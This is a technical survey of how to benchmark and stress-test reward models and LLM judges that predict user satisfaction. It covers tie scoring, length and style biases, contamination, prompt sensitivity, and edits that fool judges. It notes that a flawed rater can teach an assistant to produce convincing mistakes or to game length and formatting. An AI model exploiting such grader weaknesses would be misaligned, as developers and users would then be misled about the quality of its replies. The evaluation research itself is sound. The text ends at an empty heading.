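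Nathan Lambert, who worked on both benchmarks, advises users in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* to look at the dimensions that matter most to them instead of a single score. This seems especially right for satisfaction raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro and PGRM are half a point apart overall, but Gemini scores 16 points higher on math and 14 points lower on focus.

### Benchmarks with other kinds of right answer

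*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts that use different kinds of label. In the first part, the correct reply in each pair is the one a person voted for on Chatbot Arena, where people write their own prompts. This part has 16,038 pairs, with votes from 6,120 people. Accuracy excludes pairs where the person voted for a tie.

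Arena votes are probably the closest to satisfaction of the labels in these benchmarks, because the person who wanted the answer chose between the replies. But a vote doesn't show whether that person was satisfied, since someone who would have rated two replies 2 and 1 casts the same vote as someone who would have rated them 5 and 4. The prompts cover more than 121 languages and include 1,823 in Chinese, so a developer with a Chinese rater like the one in PersTurnBench could test the rater on those alone.

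The second part of PPE counts a reply as right if it passes an automatic check. Frick and colleagues took questions from established tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. They had one model answer each question 32 times and marked the answers with each test's own checker. They dropped most questions on which nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong, leaving 2,555 questions and 81,760 answers. The model made its errors while trying to answer correctly, so they are closer than planted errors to what a rater would see in best-of-N selection. The best rater in the paper picked the correct answer from a pair 69% of the time.

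RM-Bench (2024) tests whether a polished style can hide an error from a rater. It reuses RewardBench's prompts, and its wrong replies contain injected errors. According to Chen and colleagues, every reply comes in three levels of style, so a rater has to compare a plain correct reply with an elaborate wrong one, as well as the reverse. This test is useful for a satisfaction rater because users may well give higher ratings to replies that are longer or better formatted.

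In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the right reply depends on who asked. The benchmark started from 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each with criteria based on what the person asking had said they needed. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply to meet the criteria and another to avoid meeting them. The reply that meets the criteria counts as the right one.

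Human annotators rated both replies from 1 to 5. The right replies averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 on the personal criteria, and the wrong ones about 1.5. The wrong replies also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues describe the two sets as equally good outside the personal criteria. A rater could therefore pick the right reply fairly often without knowing anything about the user.

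The results fit this explanation. In the main test, the raters didn't see the user's profile, which consists of related questions the user had asked before. The best rater, Gemini 3 Flash, still chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. With the user's profile and criteria, it reached 98% to 99%. Only accuracy above the mid-seventies clearly requires knowledge of the individual user.

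Adding the profile directly to the prompt made standard reward models worse. Their results recovered, and often improved, when a separately trained model first turned the profile into a list of likely criteria. Wang and colleagues' satisfaction rater also worked better with a summary of the user than with raw history.

### How far the benchmarks agree

Running one of these benchmarks would be enough if they all ranked raters the same way. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.96 with RM-Bench and 0.89 with PPE's human votes. The 0.89 depends heavily on three very weak models that the researchers included for contrast. One of them scored 6% on RewardBench 2 and 36% on PPE's votes, far below guessing on both.

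Without those three, the published scores of the remaining 14 models correlate at only about 0.46. Their accuracy on the human votes ranged from 59.5% to 63.5%, and a range that narrow tends to lower a correlation. Even so, among reasonable reward models, how well a model spotted the correct reply was a poor guide to how well it predicted which reply people would choose. A developer of a satisfaction rater should run PPE's human votes as well as RewardBench 2.

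### Running a 1–5 satisfaction rater

To run a satisfaction rater on RewardBench 2, a developer gives it each prompt with one reply at a time, as a one-turn conversation, and records a score from 1 to 5. An average reward model with 8 billion parameters scores all of the replies, about 9,000, in about eight minutes on the hardware Malik and colleagues used. A judge that writes out its reasoning will take longer.

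Ties are the main complication. Suppose the scores for four replies are 4, 4, 3 and 2, and the right reply is one of the 4s. Choosing at random between the top two would be right half the time, so Malik and colleagues give half credit. The table shows how much credit other sets of scores earn.

| Score of the right reply | Scores of the wrong replies | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4, 3, 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 0.50 |
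| 4 | 4, 4, 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 0 |

A coarse scale produces ties, which move accuracy towards 25% even if the rater never scores a wrong reply above the right one. If the right reply always gets the top score but shares it with one other reply on half of the prompts, accuracy is 75%. A rater that never produces ties but picks a wrong reply on a quarter of the prompts also gets 75%. The first rater needs a finer scale and the second needs better judgment, so developers should report how often the top scores tie.

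A coarse scale can help in the Ties domain. A rater that gives every correct colour a 5 and every wrong one a 1 passes both tests easily, because the scale is too coarse to record small preferences between red and green.

RewardBench and Personalized RewardBench give no credit for ties, because the right reply must score strictly higher. A rater that gives every reply a 4 would get 0% on both, compared with 25% on the four-reply items in RewardBench 2. If 59.8% of pairs tied, as they did when Landesberg tested GPT-5, a rater could score at most 40% under this rule, but up to 70% if ties earned half credit.

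Asking for scores from 1 to 100 may not help much, since GPT-5 already used a 0–100 scale in that test. A developer can instead average the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, which turns two 4s into, say, 4.2 and 3.9. Another option is to show the judge all four replies and ask which is best. Malik and colleagues tried ratings and direct choices with each LLM judge and reported whichever worked better, so their figures for judges are somewhat inflated. A developer who plans to use 1–5 scores needs the results for that method, because a direct choice uses a different prompt and may have different faults.

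Personalised raters have a bigger problem, because the benchmarks can lack the information they need. The rater Wang and colleagues built relies on a memory of how a user rated earlier replies, and none of these benchmarks includes such ratings. A benchmark would therefore test the version without memory, which agreed with users far less than the version the developer intends to use. The profiles in Personalized RewardBench could replace part of the memory, but they contain past questions, so they don't show why a user rates one reply 3 and another 4.

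It's also hard to say what a normal score would be, because Malik and colleagues don't describe any of the 21 top raters in their table as trained on satisfaction labels. A sensible comparison would be the same language model with an ordinary quality prompt. If Qwen3-8B scored 60% on factuality when judging quality and 45% when predicting satisfaction, the satisfaction instructions would probably have caused most of the difference.

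### What a low score would reveal

A low factuality score means the rater often prefers a reply with an error to an accurate one. The rater could still predict user satisfaction correctly, because users who don't notice an error may like the reply that contains it. But the low score is a reason to be cautious about training an assistant on the rater, because the assistant could learn to produce convincing mistakes.

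A low score on precise instruction following is more likely to mean that a satisfaction rater is bad at its job. Users in PersTurnBench could give an unmet requirement as the reason for a low rating, so the rater should notice when a reply ignores one. The constraints in RewardBench 2 are artificial, though. Many people would be annoyed by a gift list that ignored their budget, but few care whether every sentence ends with an emoji. The best general raters also struggle with these constraints, so a score of 45% wouldn't set a satisfaction rater apart from them.

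A low focus score would be more worrying. The top four raters score at least 94%, and users are unlikely to be happy with an answer to a question they didn't ask. A rater that scored 60% might be rewarding fluent writing regardless of whether it answers the request.

The safety domain tests a known conflict between satisfaction and other goals. A rater that had learned the dislike of refusals that Nahar and colleagues found would give refusals low scores, so it would do badly on items where declining is the right reply. A low score in this domain would be a reason not to train on the rater alone, even if it closely matched users' ratings.

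A high safety score can also be misleading. As Malik and colleagues describe the safety domain, each item has one reply that refuses and three that comply, so a rater that always favoured refusals would get a perfect score. The original RewardBench can catch this fault because it includes 250 prompts that contain alarming words but deserve an answer, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A developer should run both sets.

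The Math subset matters mainly for assistants that do a lot of math. The Ties subset matters more than its odd examples suggest, because requests for gifts, recipes and trips also have many good answers. A rater that strongly preferred one good answer over the others for no reason would make an assistant repetitive.

None of these tests measures whether the rater's cutoff is in the right place, because shifting every score by a point leaves accuracy unchanged. They also don't measure how common dissatisfaction is among a developer's users, or test whether a rater can use someone's reaction to a reply. A developer still needs satisfaction labels from real conversations to measure these.

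### Mostly single-turn items

Most benchmark items consist of one prompt and the replies to it. A rater can do well on them without noticing that an assistant has contradicted itself or forgotten something the user said five messages earlier.

*MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this problem to the data used to train reward models. Most preference pairs either contain a single turn or share a conversation and differ only in the last reply. To create pairs that differ throughout, Li and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro play both user and assistant in two versions of a conversation. In the worse version, the assistant secretly answered a slightly altered version of the user's request at every turn.

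One reward model was trained on about 73,000 ordinary pairs, and another on the same pairs plus about 31,000 of the new ones. Each model then chose an assistant's replies in three-turn conversations, picking from two, four or eight candidates at every turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations produced with the second model, generally by a wider margin when there were more candidates.

RewardBench barely reflected this improvement. The second model scored higher overall (87.2% compared with 85.7%), with the biggest gain in reasoning, but slightly lower on chat (91.6% compared with 91.9%). A developer looking at the chat score would have concluded that the extra training did not help with conversations.

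The evidence would be stronger if people had judged the conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the extra training data, simulated the user and picked the winners, so the second model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. Single-turn items are also less of a limitation for a rater that only chooses between replies to a first message. To test a rater that scores long conversations, a developer could build a small set of items from real chats, each pairing a good reply with one that ignores something the user said earlier.

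### Errors in running the benchmark

A rater's score can also depend on how someone runs it. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who ran RewardBench's software on another preference dataset and got accuracies of 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% for the same reward model. The user changed only the batch size, the number of replies processed at once.

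The investigation found several causes. Some software cut off the end of long replies, including the marker at which the reward model produces its score. Some runs used the wrong chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the assistant's. One type of model gave five copies of the same text in a batch scores ranging from about −2.0 to −2.7.

Fixing the truncation and formatting made the results steadier, but Interconnects still describes an error of 1% to 3% as unavoidable on most results. Two raters one point apart on a leaderboard may therefore be equally good. Before a full run, developers can repeat the test with five identical copies, which takes a few minutes.

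### Contamination

A rater may have seen the test items, or close copies, during training. Most earlier benchmarks took their prompts from well-known tests, and the automatically checked part of PPE still does. Malik and colleagues used mostly unpublished prompts and checked them for overlap with twenty common evaluations.

This protects the benchmark at launch, but it can't stop developers from training on the items after publication. Developers can also overfit indirectly by repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring version of a rater. Malik and colleagues saw a possible sign of this with the first RewardBench, whose scores matched RewardBench 2 scores less closely for other people's reward models than for those Malik's team had trained.

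PPE's human votes are easier to renew, because Chatbot Arena can supply new ones at any time. A developer can also apply RewardBench 2's methods to private prompts. Focus items are especially easy to make, since a model only has to answer a slightly altered version of each request.

### Labels recoverable from surface form

A rater can sometimes pick the right reply without understanding it. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters, then tested them on pairs left out of training, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

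| Benchmark | Pairs predicted correctly from surface form |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

Chen and colleagues say the 55% to 67% range covers five public datasets, but the fifth has ratings of single replies rather than pairs, so the range comes from these four. If the predictor's scores are roughly normally distributed, 62.4% on pairs corresponds to about 38% when choosing one reply from four. A rater that scores 38% on RewardBench 2 does better than the 25% expected from guessing, but may not understand the replies at all.

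On RewardBench, choosing the shorter reply is right for 59.7% of pairs. Chen and colleagues say this is because RewardBench required the right reply to be no longer than the wrong one, which was meant to avoid rewarding raters that favor long answers but created the opposite bias. The requirement can't have applied to every pair, because the right reply is longer in 40.3% of them. Whatever its cause, the bias matters for satisfaction raters, because one trained on Amazon's labels, which deduct a point for saying too much, might score higher on RewardBench just by favoring short replies.

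PPE's coding questions may have the same problem. Frick and colleagues included a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that apparently scores responses only by length. It was right on 31% of coding pairs, so reversing its choices would be right on about 69% if few pairs tied. Only one of the 15 real raters in their comparison did better than the reversed baseline would.

Chen and colleagues' own results are somewhat reassuring. When they trained a surface predictor on one benchmark and tested it on another, its agreement with the labels fell to a kappa of 0.11 to 0.16, from about 0.25 or more on most of the original sets. Only two combinations of datasets allowed this test, but the surface cues seem largely specific to each benchmark. A satisfaction rater that has never trained on RewardBench 2 probably can't exploit them fully.

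Ma and colleagues checked Personalized RewardBench in a similar way. Predictors that used only style reached 61% to 65% accuracy, so style predicts the preferred reply about as well as it does in RewardBench. But when a language model reworded every reply while keeping its meaning, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so those models were probably responding mostly to content.

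The high figure for MT-Bench is harder to interpret because its labels are people's votes. If people prefer longer or tidier replies, a good predictor of their votes should use length and layout. The same is true of satisfaction labels. A developer can compare the satisfaction rater with a predictor trained on the same labels using only length. If the rater is barely more accurate, it may have learned little more than how long users like replies to be.

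## Experiments that repeat the measurement or edit the answer

A benchmark score shows how often a rater picks the labelled reply, but not what its choice depended on. Researchers can learn more by changing one thing and holding everything else fixed. If they score the same replies again, any difference in the scores comes from the rater or its setup. They can also edit a reply while keeping the rater the same, to see which changes affect its verdict.

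### Scoring the same replies twice

The simplest experiment is to rerun a rater with nothing changed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports this test for the LLM judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The rerun changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about one point, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

A developer could accept that much noise when comparing two assistants' averages. But rerunning the judge would change its verdict on about one prompt in five, which is a problem if the developer relies on single verdicts, perhaps to find bad turns.

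When the judge returned only a label, the share of prompts with changed outcomes was 28.2 percentage points higher than in a plain rerun, and the overall score fell by 4.09 points. With criteria that put accuracy first, the share was 6.7 points higher than in a plain rerun, but the overall score barely moved. A developer who rewords a judge's prompt and sees the same average could therefore miss changes in many individual verdicts.

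Reruns also miss consistent errors, such as always picking the reply shown first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 models from nine providers, found that models with high consistency between reruns often had a severe bias of this kind. Models' ranks also changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks, so a judge that does well on other benchmarks may do badly at judging satisfaction.

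Averaging many runs doesn't remove such errors either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that judges marking essays gave consistent scores, but each judge was biased in its own direction, so repeating the scoring only made the wrong score more precise.

### Small changes to the judge's instructions

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trivial changes to a prompt affect a judge's scores. It used four versions of each scoring prompt: the original, one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with five verbs or adjectives replaced by synonyms. Seven judges scored the same material under every version, at temperature 0.

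Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. Here the replies take the place of students and the four prompts take the place of questions. The model assumes that each reply has a fixed quality q, and that the chance of its scoring k or more is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(q − b)))

Each prompt version has its own a, which measures how sharply it separates good replies from bad ones. It has a b for each score k, and this b is the quality at which a reply has an even chance of scoring k or higher.

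Suppose a is 2 and, under the original prompt, b for a score of 4 is 0.5. A reply of quality 1 then has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If typos in the prompt raise b to 1, the same reply has a 50% chance.

Choi and colleagues calculate two statistics from the fitted model. For prompt variation, they measure how much quality differs among replies with the same score, repeat this for each version, and divide the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. They accept values up to 0.10. The other statistic is

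reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty of the estimates)

They accept values of 0.7 or more. The table shows both statistics for helpfulness on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated assistant replies.

| Judge | Prompt variation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.13 | 0.64 |
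| Qwen3-30B | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o met both limits, and no judge met them on every criterion. Gemini's prompt variation was 1.08 when it scored the complexity of the same replies. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are steadier on text, but here the larger Qwen3 model was less steady than the smaller one. All seven judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

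More detailed instructions often helped. On a set of dialogue replies, they cut GPT-4o's prompt variation for naturalness from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking it to reason before scoring cut the variation to 0.01. But asking GPT-4o-mini to reason made it less consistent on all five criteria, and its prompt variation for naturalness rose from 0.21 to 0.47. A developer therefore needs to test the exact combination of model and prompt that the rater will use.

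The prompt variation statistic can also miss a change that matters for approval. If typos make a judge lower every score by one point, the statistic stays the same, as a correlation would, because replies that had equal scores still do. Comparing the percentage of dissatisfied turns under each version would reveal the drop.

Consistent scores can still differ from human scores. On the text tasks, the judges' scores generally correlated with human ratings at only 0.2 to 0.5.

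### Changing the order or the model

Developers also replace the model behind a judge, often because a new version has come out. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang tested how this affects accuracy, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

The eight judges evaluated replies from four datasets with human labels. Three contain pairs of replies: PandaLM, a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena, and LLMBar, which is designed to mislead judges. In the fourth, Judge's Verdict, the judge grades single answers on a three-level scale. The table compares the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges.

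| Dataset | Examples | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% |

A judge almost twenty times the size was much better on LLMBar and no better on PandaLM. Yang and colleagues also ran 18 tests comparing each judge with the next size or release on the three pairwise datasets. Only two showed a reliable improvement, both from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it.

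The MiniMax releases may still have given different verdicts. An old judge and a new one that each get 90 of the same 100 pairs right could disagree on as many as 20 of them. A developer who tracks the dissatisfaction rate over time should run both judges on the same turns before switching, or a change of judge could look like a change in the assistant.

Yang and colleagues also swapped the order of the two replies in each LLMBar pair. The smallest Qwen3 judge changed its choice on 32.0% of pairs. The MiniMax judges did so on 11.7% to 14.7%, and the newest had the highest rate. Adding irrelevant padding to a reply affected 54.7% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts.

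*Reliability without Validity* reports length bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its models. Despite the apparent contradiction, both studies could be right because they used different measures and different models. A developer can find out whether a particular rater has length bias by padding some replies and scoring them again.

Some developers have a judge vote several times and take the majority. This works only if the judge makes different mistakes each time. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between errors in repeated votes was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

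Newer judges seem to share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges from different companies with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no explanation. When Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human labels, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. Independent errors would have produced about 50%.

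On single dialogue turns, these four judges agreed with one another (quadratic weighted kappa 0.57) more than with the human labels (0.39). Errors in the labels may explain some of this gap. Each human rater's agreement with the others was only 0.36, and when a label is wrong, all the judges that rated the turn correctly appear to share an error. Still, agreement between judges from different companies is weak evidence that any of them is right.

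### Reliability statistics that describe the test set

Zhu found that the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, was almost the same for a real judge's verdicts as for error-free ones. The formula shows why it says so little about the judge. For a checklist of K items, it is

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

If half of the answers satisfy an item, its variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the variances of ten such items add up to 2.5. The coefficient then depends only on how much the total scores vary between answers. The table shows the coefficient that a judge would get if it made no mistakes.

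| Test answers | Variance of the totals | KR-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in quality | 2.5 | 0 |
| Fairly mixed | 4.7 | 0.52 |
| Very mixed | 6.25 | 0.67 |

The formula doesn't compare verdicts with the correct ones. A judge's mistakes affect the coefficient only by changing the variances, and the choice of answers usually changes the variances much more. In Zhu's simulations, a judge that was wrong on 10% of items got a coefficient of 0.451 on one set of answers, and a judge that was wrong on 20% got 0.457 on a more varied set.

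Errors can even raise the coefficient. Zhu calculates that random errors at the real judge's rates would have lowered it to about 0.470, but the judge's actual errors were concentrated in certain answers and questions, which brought it back up to 0.522. Coincidence therefore partly explains why the coefficient was so close to its error-free value, but it doesn't explain the large effect of the test set.

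Zhu points out that the reliability threshold of 0.7 in the study by Choi and colleagues has a similar weakness. Suppose a judge's quality estimates have an average uncertainty of 0.3. If the estimated quality of the replies has a variance of 1, reliability is 1 / 1.3, or 0.77, and the judge passes. If the replies are more similar, with a variance of 0.5, reliability is 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.63, and the judge fails, although its estimates are just as precise.

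Choi and colleagues interpret low reliability as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge, but their own results give reason to doubt this. When the judges decided whether dialogue replies were understandable, all seven had a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53. It seems unlikely that GPT-4o can't recognise an understandable sentence. Reliability may have been low because nearly all of the replies were understandable and the judges had only two scores to choose from.

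The judges' reliability in rating naturalness, coherence and engagingness also depended on the rating scale. It ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale, and from 0.90 to 0.95 when the same judges used a five-point scale.

The objection is weaker when several judges score the same replies on the same scale, since the test set then can't explain the differences between the judges. It also doesn't affect Zhu's recommendation to reword the prompt. A fixed pass mark is the main problem, especially for satisfaction raters. If users give most replies a 4 or 5, a good rater could fall short of 0.7, and a developer could raise its score above 0.7 by adding some terrible replies to the test.

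### Reporting errors in each direction

Zhu recommends comparing the judge with known answers and reporting two error rates. The false-accept rate is the share of bad cases the judge passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of good cases it fails. For a satisfaction rater, these are the share of dissatisfied turns it rates as satisfied and the share of satisfied turns it rates as dissatisfied.

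Suppose a rater has a false-accept rate of 50% and a false-reject rate of 3%, and users dislike 120 of an assistant's 1,000 turns. The rater flags 60 of those turns and about 26 of the other 880. It therefore reports a dissatisfaction rate of 8.6%, so the assistant would pass a limit of 10% that it really exceeds. A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-reject rate) / (1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate)

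This gives (0.086 − 0.03) / 0.47, or 12%. The correction works only if the error rates also hold for the new assistant, which was doubtful in the replay test of PersTurnBench. It also relies on the users' labels being correct. Zhu knew the right answers because they were built into the test, but users can choose a satisfaction label by mistake or may exaggerate their satisfaction to be polite.

The error rates are more useful when a developer breaks them down. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting a few items might prevent many of the errors. A satisfaction rater's errors could also be concentrated in one kind of task or one reason for complaint.

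Evaluators should also report missing verdicts. Zhu's judge returned unusable output for 30 of 210 answers. With a pass mark of five items, its pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the answers it scored, but for only 79.5% of all 210 if each missing verdict counts as an error.

A developer without labels can still reword the instructions several times and measure how much the scores change. Zhu's simulations show that three wordings are too few to estimate this change precisely.

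### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

Chen and colleagues measure their two requirements for a judge with two rates:

- Invariance, S, is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity, R, is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes.

Averaging the two rates would hide the difference between a good judge and a useless one. Here are three judges that ignore what a reply says:

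| Judge | S | R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Changes its verdict after every edit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flips a coin each time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A real judge with an S of 0.9 and an R of 0.1 would have the same average. Sensitivity alone is no better a guide, because the coin scores higher on it than most of the judges Chen and colleagues tested.

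A harmonic mean, which is low whenever either rate is low, would give 0 to the first two judges in the table. But a judge with an S of 0.9 and an R of 0.4 would get the same 0.55 as one with these rates reversed. The former misses most of the changes that matter, while the latter changes most of its verdicts over things like formatting. A developer would have to fix these faults differently, so both rates are worth reporting.

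In the test with scientific claims, one language model edited the sentences, and a model from another family checked the edits. Some edits changed a claim's meaning, such as by turning "some" into "all" or deleting a cautious "may". Harmless edits changed the formatting, formality or order of clauses.

Three people then labelled all 478 pairs of original and edited sentences without knowing which was which. The researchers kept only edits whose effect most annotators confirmed, which left 246 meaningful and 96 harmless ones. Human labels matter here because a model labelling the edits might share the judges' blind spots.

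The seven judges graded the sentences on a scale. Chen and colleagues converted the grades into verdicts using a separate cutoff for each judge, at which at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. Average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319, but sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The judges were better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more cases (0.383) than when an edit made it sound more certain (0.262). They reacted to only 21% of the edits that removed a cautious word, although the annotators usually agreed that these edits made the claim too strong.

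The invariance figure of 0.945 excludes edits that add padding or detail. Chen and colleagues had planned to include them, but the annotators disagreed too often about whether they were harmless. The judges may therefore be less consistent than the figure indicates when length varies. Any edits that the annotators misread as meaningful would make the measured sensitivity too low.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) described tests with edits that reverse the correct verdict and tests with edits that only reformat or paraphrase. Chen and colleagues wrote a few months later that they knew of no earlier measurement of sensitivity in judges, but their study does add human decisions about which edits matter.

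### The same test on a satisfaction rater

*CAUSE* (2024) applied a related idea to user satisfaction by replacing the assistant's last reply in a conversation with an altered one. Two people then relabelled the user's satisfaction, and a third settled disagreements. A developer would also need harmless edits to measure both rates.

Suppose a user asks for a short message that cancels Thursday's dentist appointment and requests a morning appointment next week. The assistant writes, "Hi, I need to cancel my appointment on Thursday. Do you have anything next week in the morning?" The user is satisfied. The table shows two harmless edits to this message and two meaningful ones, with made-up scores from a rater that gave the original a 5. A score of 3 or less counts as dissatisfied.

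| Edit | Should the verdict change? | New score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi" becomes "Hello" | No | 5 | Satisfied |
| "need to" becomes "have to" | No | 4 | Satisfied |
| "Thursday" becomes "Tuesday" | Yes | 3 | Dissatisfied |
| "in the morning" disappears | Yes | 4 | Satisfied |

The rater's verdict stays the same after both harmless edits, so S is 1. It changes after only one of the two meaningful edits, so R is 0.5. Removing "in the morning" lowered the score, but not enough to cross the cutoff. That drop would be enough for a system that chooses between the two versions, since the complete message still scores higher, but not for counting dissatisfied turns.

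The drop to 4 after "have to" doesn't affect S, but it means the rater gives a harmless rewording the same score as a message that leaves out part of the request. A developer who looked only at verdicts would miss this, so it helps to record the scores too.

A real test would need far more edits. Even with 200 meaningful edits, the margin of error on R is about seven points either way. R also counts any change of verdict, including when a rater reports more satisfaction after an edit has spoiled the reply. For satisfaction, counting only changes in the right direction makes more sense.

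It is harder to decide which edits are harmless when a rater predicts satisfaction than when it judges scientific claims. One user may like a bulleted list that another finds irritating, and changing "Hi" to "Hello" could bother someone who asked for a casual tone. The safest edits for testing a general rater are those that break an explicit request. For a personalised rater, the user whose satisfaction it predicts would have to rate the edited replies.

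### Replies repaired with user feedback

Edits can also improve a bad reply. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested whether a judge prefers a reply that fixes what a user complained about. They had a language model revise each faulty reply twice, once with the user's feedback and once without it. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then saw the conversation and both revisions in random order, but not the feedback, and chose the better revision or called a tie.

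Some of the faulty replies came from real conversations in which the user had complained. The researchers used only complaints that a language model classified as applying to anyone asking the same question. A person checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86.1% of them.

For the rest, the researchers planted errors in answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. In one example, they removed the condition that limited a delete command to inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Because the researchers knew each error, they could write feedback explaining how to fix it.

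Either revision might fix the problem, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each one with the feedback and judge whether it fixed the problem. They then looked only at pairs in which the revision made with feedback fixed it and the other did not. The table calls these revisions the repaired and unrepaired replies.

| Problem | Model that revised the replies | Pairs | Judge chose repaired | Judge chose unrepaired | Tie |
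|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted error | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real complaint | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real complaint | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

On real complaints, the judge chose the repaired reply in only 34% of the pairs from the stronger model and 54% of those from the weaker one. If these labels are right, a developer using this judge could conclude that listening to users makes an assistant worse.

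However, the labels for the real complaints are weak. In a sample of the decisions about whether a revision had fixed the problem, agreement with a human annotator was high for planted errors (kappa 0.81, 94 samples) but low for real complaints (kappa 0.24, 63 samples). Real complaints can be as vague as "that's wrong", which gives no indication of what a correct reply would look like.

As a rough calculation, if half of all revisions succeed, a kappa of 0.24 means the labels are right about 62% of the time. Each pair in the table depends on two such labels, one for each revision. If their errors were independent, both would be right for only about 38% of pairs. Even a good judge might then seem to choose the repaired reply in roughly a third of cases. The real figures may be much better, but the check is too weak to rule out figures this bad.

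Nobody checked the judge's choices between replies against human choices either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small comparison, but people found the task very difficult because the replies were long and covered many specialist topics. The unrepaired replies had also been revised, so some may have been better in other ways, though that does less to justify choosing a reply whose remaining error would delete a company's accounts.

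The planted errors are therefore the better evidence, and the judge's 54.6% on the stronger model's pairs is still poor. These were hard cases, because Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix them without help. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's pairs, it chose the repaired reply 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time if it needed feedback. A judge seems more likely to overlook a problem it couldn't have solved itself.

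A polished style may also distract the judge. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash again revised its unrepaired replies to the planted errors, with and without feedback. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose that version 34.2% of the time. A larger share of the changes made without feedback were to tone, length and layout, and the researchers think the judge favoured these.

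The same judge chose an original answer over a copy with a planted error at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. This comparison was easier because the error was almost the only difference between the two answers. A test that uses only small edits can therefore overstate how well a judge will do on replies written separately, which differ in many ways at once.

A developer can build both kinds of test for a satisfaction rater from turns that users disliked. Someone fixes the fault the user named, and the user confirms the fix. The rater then compares the repaired reply with the original, and with a more polished version of the original that still has the fault. If the rater scores the repaired reply above the original but not above the polished version, better writing can probably mask the fault.

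## Experiments that use the rater to select answers or train a model

Experiments with edited replies show what changes a rater's scores, but not how much a developer gains by using those scores. To measure the gain, researchers use the scores to select replies or train an assistant, then judge the results by a method other than the rater.

### Letting a judge choose

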